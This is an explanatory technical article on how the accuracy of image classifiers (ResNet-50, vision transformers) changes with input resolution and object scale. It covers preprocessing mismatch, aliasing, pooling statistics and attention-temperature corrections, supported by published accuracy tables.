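# Robustness of Image Classifiers to Changes in Resolution and Scale

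## How image size enters a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "teapot". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using numbers, called weights, that are learned from labelled examples. Engineers usually train a network on pictures of one size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, whatever the size of the original photographs. Pictures vary more in use. A bird may fill the frame or sit in a corner of it, and a distant camera may record only a few dozen pixels of the object to be classified. Accuracy changes with these differences, sometimes by a few percentage points, and sometimes it falls almost to zero.

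Scale robustness is how well a classifier's accuracy holds when the input resolution, the apparent object size, or the detail in the image changes. Input resolution is the height and width in pixels of the array that the network receives, and apparent object size is the number of pixels an object spans in that array. Each of the three can change without the others, and studies do not always separate them.

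### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from Flickr and other search engines. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that researchers normally mean, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Each image has one correct label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring.

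The collection includes 120 breeds of dog, and telling one breed from another can depend on fine detail that a small image lacks. Its objects also tend to be large. In the average category, the object fills 35.8% of the image area, which is about 60% of the side length if the object is square. Among the 537 categories with the smallest objects, the average is 24.1%.

### Inside a convolutional network

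A convolutional network processes the array with kernels, small grids of weights that are often 3 by 3. Each kernel slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new array, called a feature map or channel. A layer has many kernels, each producing its own map, and the next layer slides its kernels over these maps.

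*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the width of a feature map as the number of steps the kernel makes, plus one for its starting position. Convolutions lose pixels at the borders, so designers add a rim of extra pixels called padding. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5 by 5 kernels without padding cut a 240-pixel image to 200 pixels. Designers also choose the stride, the distance the kernel moves at each step. A stride of 2 skips every other position and roughly halves the width of the map.

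ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that recurs throughout this literature, halves the width and height of its feature map five times. For a 224-pixel input, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) lists widths of 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so neighbouring cells in the last grid are 32 input pixels apart. The same weights can be applied to other input sizes, and only the grid size changes. However, the convolutions do not adjust to the size of an object. A kernel three pixels wide covers three pixels whether a dog's eye spans three or thirty, so the network has to learn each appearance from examples.

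Batch normalisation carries statistics from training into testing. ResNet-50 applies it after every convolution to shift and rescale each channel to a standard mean and spread. During training, it computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images. After training, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains, it uses fixed estimates from the training data. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) treats those estimates as learned by the network, so they can fail on unfamiliar data. Resizing the images can cause this failure.

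The other component is global average pooling, which replaces each channel of the final grid with its average. The last layer therefore always receives a vector of the same length (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50), which lets the network accept any input size. However, the distribution of these averages depends on the number of cells in the grid. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, measured the effect in a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, where the final grid is 7 by 7. At a 64-pixel input the grid is only 2 by 2, and the share of pooled values equal to zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%, while the share above 2 rises from 1.2% to 11.9%. The last layer then receives values distributed differently from those it was trained on.

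### Inside a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding kernels over it, and turns each patch into a vector called a token (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). An image of height H and width W with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² tokens, so with 16-pixel patches a 224×224 image gives 196 tokens and a 112×112 image gives 49. The network adds one more, the class token, and uses its final state to make the prediction.

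The order of the tokens carries no information about where each patch came from, so the network adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector for the patch's place in the grid. This ties the model to its training resolution, because a larger image has places with no learned embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues filled in the missing embeddings by interpolating between the learned ones.

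The tokens then exchange information through attention. Each token assigns a score to every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights: a token with score s gets e^s divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, works through what happens to these weights as the number of tokens grows. Suppose a token that stays single as the image grows, such as the class token, holds half the weight against 196 patches of equal score. Quadrupling the height and width of the image gives 3,136 patches, and if no score changes, the single token's share falls from 50% to about 6%. The harm comes from this loss of weight on anything that does not multiply with the patches. If a token attended only to patches, and each patch were replaced by sixteen exact copies, every region of the picture would keep the same total weight.

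### Standard preprocessing

Photographs come in many sizes, so software crops and resizes them before classification, and it does so differently in training and in testing. The usual training step is the random resized crop. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, recommended taking a random patch that covers 8% to 100% of the image area, with an aspect ratio between 3/4 and 4/3, and resizing it to the network's input size. The widely used PyTorch library has the same default ranges in its *RandomResizedCrop*.

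The usual test procedure resizes an image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops the central 224 by 224 square. PyTorch's *resnet50* page lists a top-1 accuracy of 76.13% for its older weights under this procedure. The random crops used in training tend to magnify their contents, so objects look larger on average in training than in testing, a discrepancy known as the train-test mismatch.

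Preprocessing described as "standard" varies, though. Kaiming He and colleagues trained the original ResNets by resizing each image's shorter side to a random length between 256 and 480 pixels and cutting a 224-pixel square from the result. PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 weights, which reach 80.858% accuracy, are tested on images resized to 232 pixels instead of 256, so an object 112 pixels wide under the older test procedure is about 101 pixels wide under the newer one. The recipe in PyTorch's *How to Train State of the Art Models Using TorchVision Latest Primitives* trains on 176-pixel crops. It also changes much else, so the extra accuracy is not the effect of the resize.

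### Three manipulations that share a name

When a paper reports accuracy "at low resolution" or "at a smaller scale", the experimenters may have done any of three things.

*Direct resizing* feeds the network a smaller or larger array. *Downsampling and enlarging* shrinks the image, which discards detail, and then stretches it back to the usual input size without recovering that detail. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested models this way by reducing images to between 16 and 128 pixels and then applying each model's normal preprocessing. *Shrinking in the frame* keeps the array at its usual size and makes the picture smaller inside it. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) reduced images to 100 pixels on the shorter side, placed them at a random spot in a 224-pixel frame, and filled the rest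 with black or with a blend of nearby colours.

The table shows how each manipulation affects an object 112 pixels wide and high in a 224-pixel image. The object fills a quarter of the image's area, close to the average for ImageNet's smaller-object categories. Detail is the number of distinct samples across the object, and the figures in brackets are the number of patches it covers, by area.

| Manipulation | Array | Apparent object size | Detail in the object | ResNet-50 final grid | 16-pixel patches |
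|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224 × 224 | 112 px | 112 × 112 | 7 × 7 | 196 (49) |
| Direct resizing, smaller | 112 × 112 | 56 px | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 49 (about 12) |
| Direct resizing, larger | 448 × 448 | 224 px | 112 × 112 | 14 × 14 | 784 (196) |
| Downsampling to 112 and enlarging | 224 × 224 | 112 px | 56 × 56 | 7 × 7 | 196 (49) |
| Shrinking to 112 in the frame | 224 × 224 | 56 px | 56 × 56 | 7 × 7 | 196 (about 12) |

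A 112-pixel input produces a 4 by 4 grid because its map is seven cells wide before the last downsampling step, and a stride of 2 lands on cells one, three, five and seven.

Downsampling an image and enlarging it again is the cleanest test of detail loss, because the object's size and both grids stay the same as in the original. Direct resizing to 112 pixels and shrinking in the frame both produce a 56-pixel object with the same detail. If a network does better on one than on the other, the cause is the size of the grid, the position embeddings, or the filler, which occupies about three quarters of the cells that ResNet-50 averages in its last step.

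The 448-pixel row is for an enlarged 224-pixel image, which has more pixels and tokens but no more detail. If the image were instead resized from a large original photograph, the object could have up to 224 by 224 real samples. Bruce tests these cases separately, with one set of tests on enlarged crops, another on resized originals, and a third on only those images whose originals have full detail at the size in question.

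A classifier's measured accuracy on small images can depend heavily on whether they are enlarged before entering the network. In *Multi-scale Unified Network for Image Classification*, Liu, Zhu and Liu (2024) report 75.18% accuracy for ResNet-50 at 224 pixels. On 32-pixel images, accuracy is 4.48% when the network receives them directly and 19.64% when they are first enlarged to 224. A table note mentions resizing the training images for the direct case, which might mean that the researchers trained separate networks. But their direct figure at 128 pixels, 64.68%, is close to the 65.4% that Touvron and colleagues got from a ResNet-50 trained at 224 and tested at 128, which suggests that they did not.

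None of the three quite reproduces a distant object. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026), on a system that identifies birds of prey through a zoom camera, tests its classifier on images that have been downsampled and then enlarged. According to the paper, this procedure leaves out atmospheric turbulence, video compression, motion blur and cropping errors. Its low-resolution figures are therefore closer to an upper bound on field performance than to an estimate of it.

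### Measures, and what they hide

The simplest measure is the accuracy curve, which gives top-1 accuracy at several image sizes. For ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels and tested by direct resizing, Touvron and colleagues report 29.4% at 64 pixels, 65.4% at 128, 77.0% at 224, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. Apparent size, grid and detail can all change together along such a curve, so it cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't show which images the network classifies correctly. Accuracy is almost equal at 224 and 448 pixels, but the network could be right about a rather different set of images at each size.

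Some studies reduce the curve to one number. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, adds margins of 0.25 to 2 times the image size and takes the area under the resulting curve, counting only images that the model answered correctly at the original size. This restriction removes only some of the lucky guesses on hard images, and it gives no credit for images that the model gets right only after the change. Two models can also have the same area when one declines steadily and the other stays stable before dropping sharply.

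Relative robustness is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the original ones. On Touvron and colleagues' figures, it is 0.85 at 128 pixels, 0.38 at 64, and slightly above 1 at 288. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (Kirupakaran, 2026) uses the same ratio under another name and derives from it a "characteristic scale", the smallest relative size at which a model keeps a set fraction of its original accuracy. Effective robustness instead measures how far a model's accuracy under a distribution shift (any systematic difference between training and test images) exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

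Relative robustness, the ratio of a network's accuracy on reduced images to its accuracy on full-size ones, does not show how accurate the network was to begin with. A network that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and one that falls from 50% to 40% scores 0.80, although the first is more accurate at both sizes. The ratio is especially misleading near chance level. Pathak and colleagues give the example of ALBEF, a model that matches images with text, on a test with 100 types of aircraft. Its accuracy was 2.7% on full-size images and 1% on 16-pixel ones, the same as guessing, yet its relative robustness was 37%, among the highest scores.

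They correct this by multiplying the ratio by 1 − e^(−200E²), where E is the gap between the model's full-size accuracy and chance. The factor is almost 1 for a model far above chance. For ALBEF on aircraft it is about 0.06, which reduces the 37% to roughly 2%. They considered counting only the images that a model classifies correctly at full size, as *Can't Find Waldo* does, but judged that tracking every prediction might not be practical on very large datasets.

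Measures of prediction change ignore whether the label is correct. Azulay and Weiss enlarged the picture inside its black frame by one pixel, from 100 to 101, and recorded how often the network's top label changed, which they call the probability of a top-1 change. A change may mean little if two labels were nearly tied, so they also report the mean absolute change, the average shift in the probability that the network assigns to its original top label. A change from a wrong label to the right one counts against the network, and a classifier that gave every picture the same label with the same probability would score perfectly on both measures.

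## What theory predicts when an image is resized

An accuracy curve shows how a network's accuracy changes with image size, but not why. Some of the reasons are purely arithmetic: how large preprocessing makes an object, which values a stride keeps, and how softmax divides attention among more tokens.

### Apparent object size in training and in testing

Touvron and colleagues derive an object's size in pixels from the geometry of the camera. An object of width R at distance Z forms an image r = fR/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. Most cameras have a field of view between 40 and 60 degrees, so f is roughly equal to the side of the image. For an image of height H and width W, f = k√(HW), with k between about 0.9 and 1.4. The object's size in pixels is therefore r = k√(HW)·r₁, where r₁ = R/Z depends only on the scene.

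In training, the random resized crop cuts out a region that covers a random fraction of the image's area. Call that fraction σ². If the image and the region are both square, the region is σ√(HW) pixels wide. The software resizes it to K_train pixels, so it multiplies every length by

s = K_train / (σ√(HW)).

The object then spans r_train = s·r = k·K_train·r₁/σ pixels. The image's dimensions cancel out, so the object is the same size at the network's input for a 500-pixel photograph and a 4,000-pixel photograph of the same scene.

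In testing, the software resizes the whole image to K_image pixels, usually 256. The central crop that follows trims the edges and leaves the size of everything else alone. The multiplier is now K_image/√(HW), which gives r_test = k·K_image·r₁. Dividing one size by the other,

r_test / r_train = σ · K_image / K_train = σ · 256/224 ≈ 1.14σ.

Touvron and colleagues' published formula for the region mistakenly gives it an area of σHW instead of σ²HW, which contradicts their equation for s. The rest of their argument needs σ². They let σ range from 0.28 to 1, and 0.28 is the square root of 0.08, the smallest share of the area that PyTorch crops by default. The published formula would put the average ratio at 0.95 and nearly eliminate the mismatch.

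To find the average with the consistent form, note that the software draws σ² uniformly, so large values of σ come up more often than small ones. The density of σ is 2σ/(1 − 0.08), and integrating σ against it gives

E[σ] = (2/3) · (1 − 0.28³)/(1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71.

Multiplying by 256/224 gives 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues round to 0.80. An object is therefore on average about four fifths as wide in a test image as in a training image.

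The size at which an object appears in training varies widely around the average. An object that fills half the width of a square photograph is always 128 pixels wide in testing. In training it is 112 pixels wide if the crop takes the whole image, 158 if σ is 0.71, and 396 if the crop takes 8% of the area, in which case most of the object lies outside the frame. About a quarter of training crops show the object smaller than it appears in testing.

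The result seems to change little for real photographs, which are rarely square. In a 4:3 photograph, a square crop can cover at most 75% of the area, and the test procedure scales the picture by its shorter side. Accounting for both gives 0.82.

The obvious remedy is to enlarge the test image by 1/0.80, or 1.25, which means resizing to 320 pixels and cropping to 280. The mean of r_train/r_test is higher, at 1.36, because the most tightly cropped images count for more in it, which suggests a test crop of about 306 pixels. The derivation therefore gives a range of crop sizes, from 280 to about 306 pixels, depending on the average used. The ResNet-50 that Touvron and colleagues trained at 224 pixels did best at 288, inside that range. When they trained without the random resized crop, the gain from larger test images fell from 1.4 percentage points to 0.6.

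### Sampling and shiftable feature maps

The derivation so far treats the network as a black box that performs best on objects of a familiar size. Azulay and Weiss examine the internal workings of a convolutional network, where an object's position relative to the kernel's steps also matters.

If a convolutional layer applies its kernel at every pixel, shifting the image shifts the layer's responses by the same distance, and their sum over all positions stays the same as long as the object remains in the frame. A network built only from such layers and global pooling would give the same answer wherever the object was in the frame, for any image, including images unlike those in its training set.

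When the strides in a convolutional network together keep one position in every s along each axis, exact invariance is guaranteed only for shifts that are multiples of s in both directions. InceptionResNetV2, a deep convolutional network that Azulay and Weiss tested, has s = 60, so the guarantee covers one shift in 3,600. ResNet-50 has s = 32, so the guarantee covers one in 1,024.

A weaker property can rescue the pooled sum. Suppose the stride keeps only the positions x₁, x₂ and so on. Azulay and Weiss, borrowing a term from earlier work on image filters, call the map shiftable if the kept values determine all the others by interpolation:

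r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed interpolating function. By the sampling theorem, a map is shiftable exactly when the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in it. For a stride of 2, the finest ripple in the map must measure at least four pixels from crest to crest. A map with finer ripples suffers aliasing: the samples mix them up with coarser ones.

Global pooling over a shiftable map is translation invariant, and the proof takes one line. Sum the definition over every x and swap the order of the two sums:

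Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

K is the sum of B over all positions, and it is the same for every i because shifting B does not change its sum. As shown above, the left-hand side does not change when the image moves, so the sum over the kept positions does not change either, although the individual values do.

In signal processing, the standard way to make a map shiftable is to blur it before sampling. Blurring isn't enough in a neural network because of the ReLU, a function that ResNet-50 and many other networks apply after most convolutions. The ReLU sets every negative number to zero, usually after the layer has subtracted a learned amount called the bias. Azulay and Weiss give a small example with a single spike and the same spike shifted one pixel to the left.

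| Signal | Original | Blurred with weights 1 4 6 4 1 | Every second value kept | Values up to 5 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 0 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Spike moved one pixel | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 0 6 0 0 |
| Sums | 1 and 1 | 16 and 16 | 8 and 8 | 0 and 6 |

The blur keeps the two sums equal through the sampling step, but the last step makes the pooled sum depend on a one-pixel shift. Azulay and Weiss call that step a ReLU with a bias of 5. A standard ReLU would also subtract the 5, giving sums of 0 and 1, whereas the 6 comes from a threshold that lets larger values through unchanged. The pooled sum depends on the shift under either reading.

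Applying the threshold before the sampling gives the same numbers, because the threshold treats each value separately. On the full blurred map, only the central 6 passes the threshold, so the smooth bump becomes a spike again, and sampling with a stride of 2 either hits or misses it. Even an ideal filter, which removes all frequencies above the limit and no others, would not fix this. With that filter, the samples of one signal are a single 1, while the largest samples of the other are two values of about 0.64. Both sets of samples add up to 1, but a ReLU with a bias between 0.64 and 1 sets the second signal to zero and keeps part of the first.

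The new frequencies come from the ReLU's sharp corner. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) passed pure sine waves through a ReLU and two smoother functions. All three added higher frequencies, but those added by the smoother functions weakened much faster as frequency increased.

Resizing an image by one pixel is nearly a collection of shifts. When a picture grows from 100 to 101 pixels with its left edge fixed, a point 20 pixels from that edge moves by 0.2 pixels and a point 80 pixels away moves by 0.8. An eye 10 pixels wide becomes 10.1 pixels wide, which would barely change a detector's response. Azulay and Weiss extend their proof about shifts to this kind of change. The pooled sum stays the same if the map is shiftable and if each detector's responses, along with the part of the image that produces them,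 lie in a region that moves as one. If the map isn't shiftable, some parts of the animal land on the sampling grid and others fall between its points, so the pooled sum can change sharply even though the picture looks identical to a person.

The extension works only for small changes in size. If the image is doubled in size, a 10-pixel-wide eye becomes 20 pixels wide, and a detector tuned to 10-pixel eyes responds differently however finely the network samples its output. The sampling theorem does not cover that case unless designers build detectors for several sizes into the network.

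### Pooling over fewer or more cells

Azulay and Weiss kept the input array at 224 pixels, so the final grid of a ResNet-50 always had 49 cells. Resizing the input itself can change the number of cells. The grid's width is the image's width divided by 32, rounded up, so going from 224 to 225 pixels increases the grid from 49 cells to 64. Touvron and colleagues found that accuracy dipped as the image passed each multiple of 32.

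The number of cells matters even though global pooling takes an average. A channel's mean may stay the same, but an average of a few values varies more around that mean than an average of many. Touvron and colleagues model this by treating each cell's value before the final ReLU as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so its output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. If the cells are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 0.58 divided by the square root of the number of cells.

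| Input width | Cells | Mean of pooled value | Standard deviation | Chance that every cell is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 6.25% |
| 224 | 49 | 0.40 | 0.08 | practically none |
| 448 | 196 | 0.40 | 0.04 | practically none |

The last layer was trained on values with a spread of 0.08. At 64 pixels, the values it receives are three and a half times as spread out, and one in sixteen is exactly zero. At 448 pixels, they are less spread out than in training.

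The model correctly predicts the direction of the change but not its size. At 64 pixels, the real network's share of zeros was 29.8%, almost five times the prediction. Real cells are not independent, because neighbouring cells cover overlapping parts of the picture, and a channel that responds to wheels is probably zero across an entire photograph of a dog.

The remedy in the first derivation, enlarging the test image, brings objects back to their training size but also adds cells, which creates a second mismatch. Touvron and colleagues tried to correct this second mismatch by fitting a curve to the pooled values at each size and rescaling them to match the training distribution, but accuracy did not improve. They suggest that a single curve for all 2,048 channels is too crude, or that the earlier layers also behave differently.

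### Attention spread over more tokens

Vision transformers have no strided layers after they divide the image into patches, and many classify from the class token instead of an average over patches. Resizing causes them difficulty through the attention softmax, whose weights must add up to one however many patches there are.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of tokens N grows, provided the scores stay within fixed limits. If every score lies between m and M, the exponential of any one score is at most e^M, and the sum of all N exponentials is at least N·e^m. So no weight can exceed e^(M−m)/N, and by the same reasoning none can fall below e^(m−M)/N.

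The wider the range of the scores, the more tokens it takes for the limit to matter. In Gemma 2B, a language model, Veličković and colleagues measured an average range of 5.7 on a text of about 4,000 tokens. At that range, the upper limit is roughly 300/N. For a 224-pixel image in 16-pixel patches, which has 197 tokens, the limit would be above 1 and have no effect. For an 896-pixel image, which has 3,137 tokens, no token could hold more than about a tenth of the weight.

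They also proved that scores do stay bounded in any transformer whose tokens come from a finite set. The result was about language, but it also applies to ordinary image patches if the position embeddings stay bounded, since each pixel takes one of 256 values per colour.

As the number of tokens grows, a token's score must exceed the others by a larger margin to keep the same share of softmax attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) calculates that if the other N − 1 tokens have equal scores, a token's score must exceed theirs by ln(N − 1) to get half the weight. This margin is 5.28 for 197 tokens and 8.05 for 3,137. The paper also considers an alternative to softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. With one common setting of that function, a token gets all the weight if its score exceeds the others by 1, however many tokens there are.

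Bruce turns the logarithm into a correction that requires no training. Before the softmax, every score is multiplied by

λ = ln N / ln N_train,

where N counts all the tokens at the test size, including the class token, and N_train counts them at the training size. For a model with 16-pixel patches trained at 224 pixels, N_train is 14² + 1 = 197. At 896 pixels N is 56² + 1 = 3,137, so λ = 8.051/5.283 = 1.524. A lead of 5.28 becomes 8.04, almost exactly what half the weight now requires.

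The table extends the earlier example, in which a single token held half the weight at 224 pixels and the patches had equal scores. The last column shows an alternative correction, the square root of λ.

| Image width | Tokens | Weight with no correction | λ | √λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 50 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 224 | 197 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 448 | 785 | 20% | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 896 | 3,137 | 6% | 1.52 | 1.23 |

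Bruce studied only enlarged images. The first row applies the same arithmetic to a small image, where the problem is the opposite and attention becomes too concentrated.

The log ratio is exact only for a token that starts with half the weight. A transformer layer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, and some are more decisive than others. Let a head's top token lead its n_train rivals by g. Its odds against them are e^g/n_train in training and e^(cg)/n at the new size, once every score has been multiplied by c. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

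c = 1 + ln(n/n_train)/g.

With 16 times as many competing tokens, ln(n/n_train) is 2.77. An attention head that puts half its weight on the top token needs a multiplier of c = 1.53 to keep that weight there, in line with λ. A head that puts 99.5% on the top token needs only 1.26, and one that puts 10% there needs 1.90, so no single multiplier preserves the weights in all three heads.

The square root comes from a different goal, keeping the entropy of attention constant. Entropy, −Σ p ln p over the weights p, measures how evenly a head spreads its attention. *TIDE* (2026), which studies image generators, gives the entropy for L tokens as ln L − v/2 when the scores are normally distributed with variance v. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies v by c². To offset an increase in ln L, c² has to rise with it, so c rises with the square root of ln L. Several image generators use √λ for this reason.

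The right rule depends on how the highest scores are spaced. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) defines N(t) as the number of tokens whose scores lie within a distance t of the highest, and shows that the critical multiplier on the scores is the maximum of ln N(t)/t. Softmax cannot separate the leading tokens when the multiplier is well below this value, and it puts nearly all the weight on one token when the multiplier is well above it. If all the other tokens trail the highest by the same distance, the critical multiplier grows like ln N, where N is the total number of tokens. If the scores are random draws from a normal distribution, the gaps between the highest ones shrink as tokens are added, and *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) shows that the critical multiplier then grows only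 like √(ln N).

Actual networks need not follow either pattern. When Hayase and Karakida gave a pretrained language model longer texts than it had trained on, the best multiplier grew like (ln N)^p, with p between 2 and 2.5. In a smaller language model that learned its own multipliers, p was between 0.4 and 0.5. These results give little support to any universal law, although neither test involved images.

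Bruce's stronger guarantee has a condition that trained networks may well not meet. Some vision transformers have registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and can absorb attention when no patch is relevant. Multiplying attention scores by λ turns e^x into N^(x/ln N_train). If a register's score exceeds every patch's by at least x, the patches' combined attention weight is at most N^(1 − x/ln N_train) times the register's. This bound shrinks towards zero as N grows only if x exceeds ln N_train, which is 5.28 at 224 pixels. For comparison, the top patch's median lead over the other patches was between 1.75 and 2.52 in six pretrained models.

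It is also unclear whether thinning is the problem to correct. When a fourfold enlargement turns each patch into about sixteen near-copies, only the tokens that stay single, such as the class token and the registers, lose attention share. If that loss is the problem, the right fix is to add ln 16, or 2.77, to the scores of those single tokens and leave the patch scores unchanged. Bruce shows that this exactly restores their share when the copies are exact. The two corrections change different scores in the same softmax, so choosing between them requires measuring accuracy.

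### From arithmetic to accuracy

None of these results includes a term for accuracy. At 896 pixels, λ is the same for every 16-pixel model trained at 224, but in Bruce's tests on enlarged images, one such model lost 49 percentage points of accuracy without the correction and another lost 14. The formula for c also overestimates the best multiplier. Using the median leads of the pretrained models, it gives multipliers of 2.10 to 2.59, while those that worked best at 896 pixels were between 1.2 and 1.7.

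It is harder to predict from theory whether training can supply the missing invariance. Convolution handles shifts by construction, at least without strides, but a network has to learn to handle changes of size from examples. Azulay and Weiss distinguish two kinds of invariance a network might learn. A fully invariant classifier gives the same answer to any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns like those in its training set. Random cropping doesn't favor full invariance over partial, because the network can reach zero training error with either.

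ImageNet's photographs make it easier for a network to do well without learning to recognise objects at every position and size. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in its pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all were centred close-ups of the face. A network can handle every shift and size in that narrow range and never learn to recognise a distant terrier. Training on such pictures doesn't require a network to handle a wider range, but that doesn't prove it must fail to.

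Vasconcelos and colleagues prove that one type of layer in ResNet-50 cannot learn to prevent aliasing, whatever the training data. ResNet-50 has shortcut connections that carry a block's input past its convolutions. In the blocks that shrink the map, the shortcut uses a kernel 1 pixel wide with a stride of 2, so it reads only one position in four. Such a kernel multiplies every frequency by the same number, so no choice of weights can make it blur. The proof does not settle what the whole network can learn. Larger kernels elsewhere can learn to blur, and earlier layers could learn to pass on maps that are already smooth, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. Later layers could also learn to ignore distorted features.

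## Convolutional networks tested on resized images

Researchers can predict from the arguments about sampling and pooling how resizing should change a convolutional network's behaviour, but they have to measure how much accuracy it loses. They do this by resizing the test images while keeping the trained network's weights fixed. The method takes little compute because it requires no training, and many of the best-known figures on resizing come from it.

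### Smaller and larger inputs

Touvron and colleagues trained ResNet-50 at several input resolutions and tested each model on directly resized images. The table gives the top-1 accuracy, in per cent, of four of these models.

| Test size | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
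| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 288 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

The network trained at 224 pixels peaks at 288, and the other three also do best on images larger than the ones they trained on, as the derivation of apparent object size predicts. PNASNet-5-Large, a bigger network with a different design, follows the same pattern. It was trained at 331 pixels and scores 82.7% at that size, 83.2% at 395 and 82.8% at 480. Some of the gain may come from extra detail, because most ImageNet photographs have more than 224 pixels a side and a larger test image keeps more of those pixels.

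The exact position of the peak is uncertain. ResNet-50 scores 78.4% at 288 pixels and 78.3% at 320, a difference of about 50 images out of 50,000. Touvron and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.03 points for their accuracies, but this understates the error because they calculated it from subsets that shared most of their images. A simple binomial calculation gives a standard error of about 0.2 points for each accuracy. The curve is also less smooth than the table suggests. Accuracy dips as the image size passes each multiple of 32, so Touvron and colleagues ran their main tests only at those multiples.

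Shrinking test images reduces accuracy much more than enlarging them. The network trained at 224 pixels keeps 38% of its accuracy on images 3.5 times smaller, while the one trained at 64 keeps 87% on images 3.5 times larger. The random resized crop used in training probably explains most of the difference. In training at 224 pixels, an object that fills half the width of a square photograph appears at widths from 112 to 396 pixels. The same object is 256 pixels wide in a 448-pixel test image, well inside that range, but about 37 pixels wide in a 64-pixel test image, a third of the smallest training width.

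Small inputs also change the statistics of the values that reach the last layer. At 64 pixels, the share of pooled values equal to zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. Touvron and colleagues tried applying a single curve to all channels, which did not help. They also tried rescaling each channel, just before the final ReLU, to match its distribution in training. This raised accuracy at 64 pixels from 29.4% to 29.8% but lowered it at 288 pixels from 78.4% to 77.7%.

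Retraining only the ResNet-50's final classifier and last batch normalisation, using training images at the test size, worked better. On large images this recovered all the lost accuracy. Accuracy at 384 pixels rose from 77.7% to 79.0%, higher than the 78.2% of a network trained at 384 from the start. On 64-pixel images it rose to 41.7%, still more than 20 percentage points below the network trained at 64. So on small images most of the loss of accuracy comes from features computed before the last layers, which refitting the classifier cannot correct.

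### Images that have lost detail

Liu and colleagues report that ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.18% to 19.64% on images shrunk to 32 pixels and then enlarged to 224, so the drop measures lost detail and not smaller objects. They ran this test and the direct test on several networks. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for six of them.

| Network | 224 pixels | 128, direct | 128, enlarged | 32, direct | 32, enlarged |
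|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55 | 37.83 | 50.53 | – | 13.46 |
| VGG16 | 74.32 | 64.22 | 67.31 | 3.85 | 14.35 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.77 | 54.91 | 64.52 | 1.62 | 15.47 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.97 | 58.70 | 65.23 | 1.63 | 16.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.18 | 64.68 | 68.84 | 4.48 | 19.64 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.61 | 67.63 | 72.92 | 3.64 | 25.35 |

Enlarging the small image helps every network, although it adds no information. GoogLeNet applies kernels of several sizes in parallel to handle objects of different sizes, but at 32 pixels it keeps only about a fifth of its accuracy. ResNet-50, which lacks this design, keeps about a quarter.

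Liu and colleagues also tested sizes in steps of 16 pixels. For images that were reduced and then enlarged again, ResNet-50's accuracy climbs from 49.22% at 64 pixels to 71.09% at 160, barely changes up to 208 (71.84%), then jumps to 75.18% at 224. The other networks they tested this way show the same jump, of about 3 to 4 points. Lost detail can hardly explain it, because an image reduced to 208 pixels has lost very little. More likely, the resizing itself lowers accuracy, for instance because interpolating twice blurs the picture or because the resized images were cropped slightly differently. If so, about 3 points of every loss in that curve come from the procedure.

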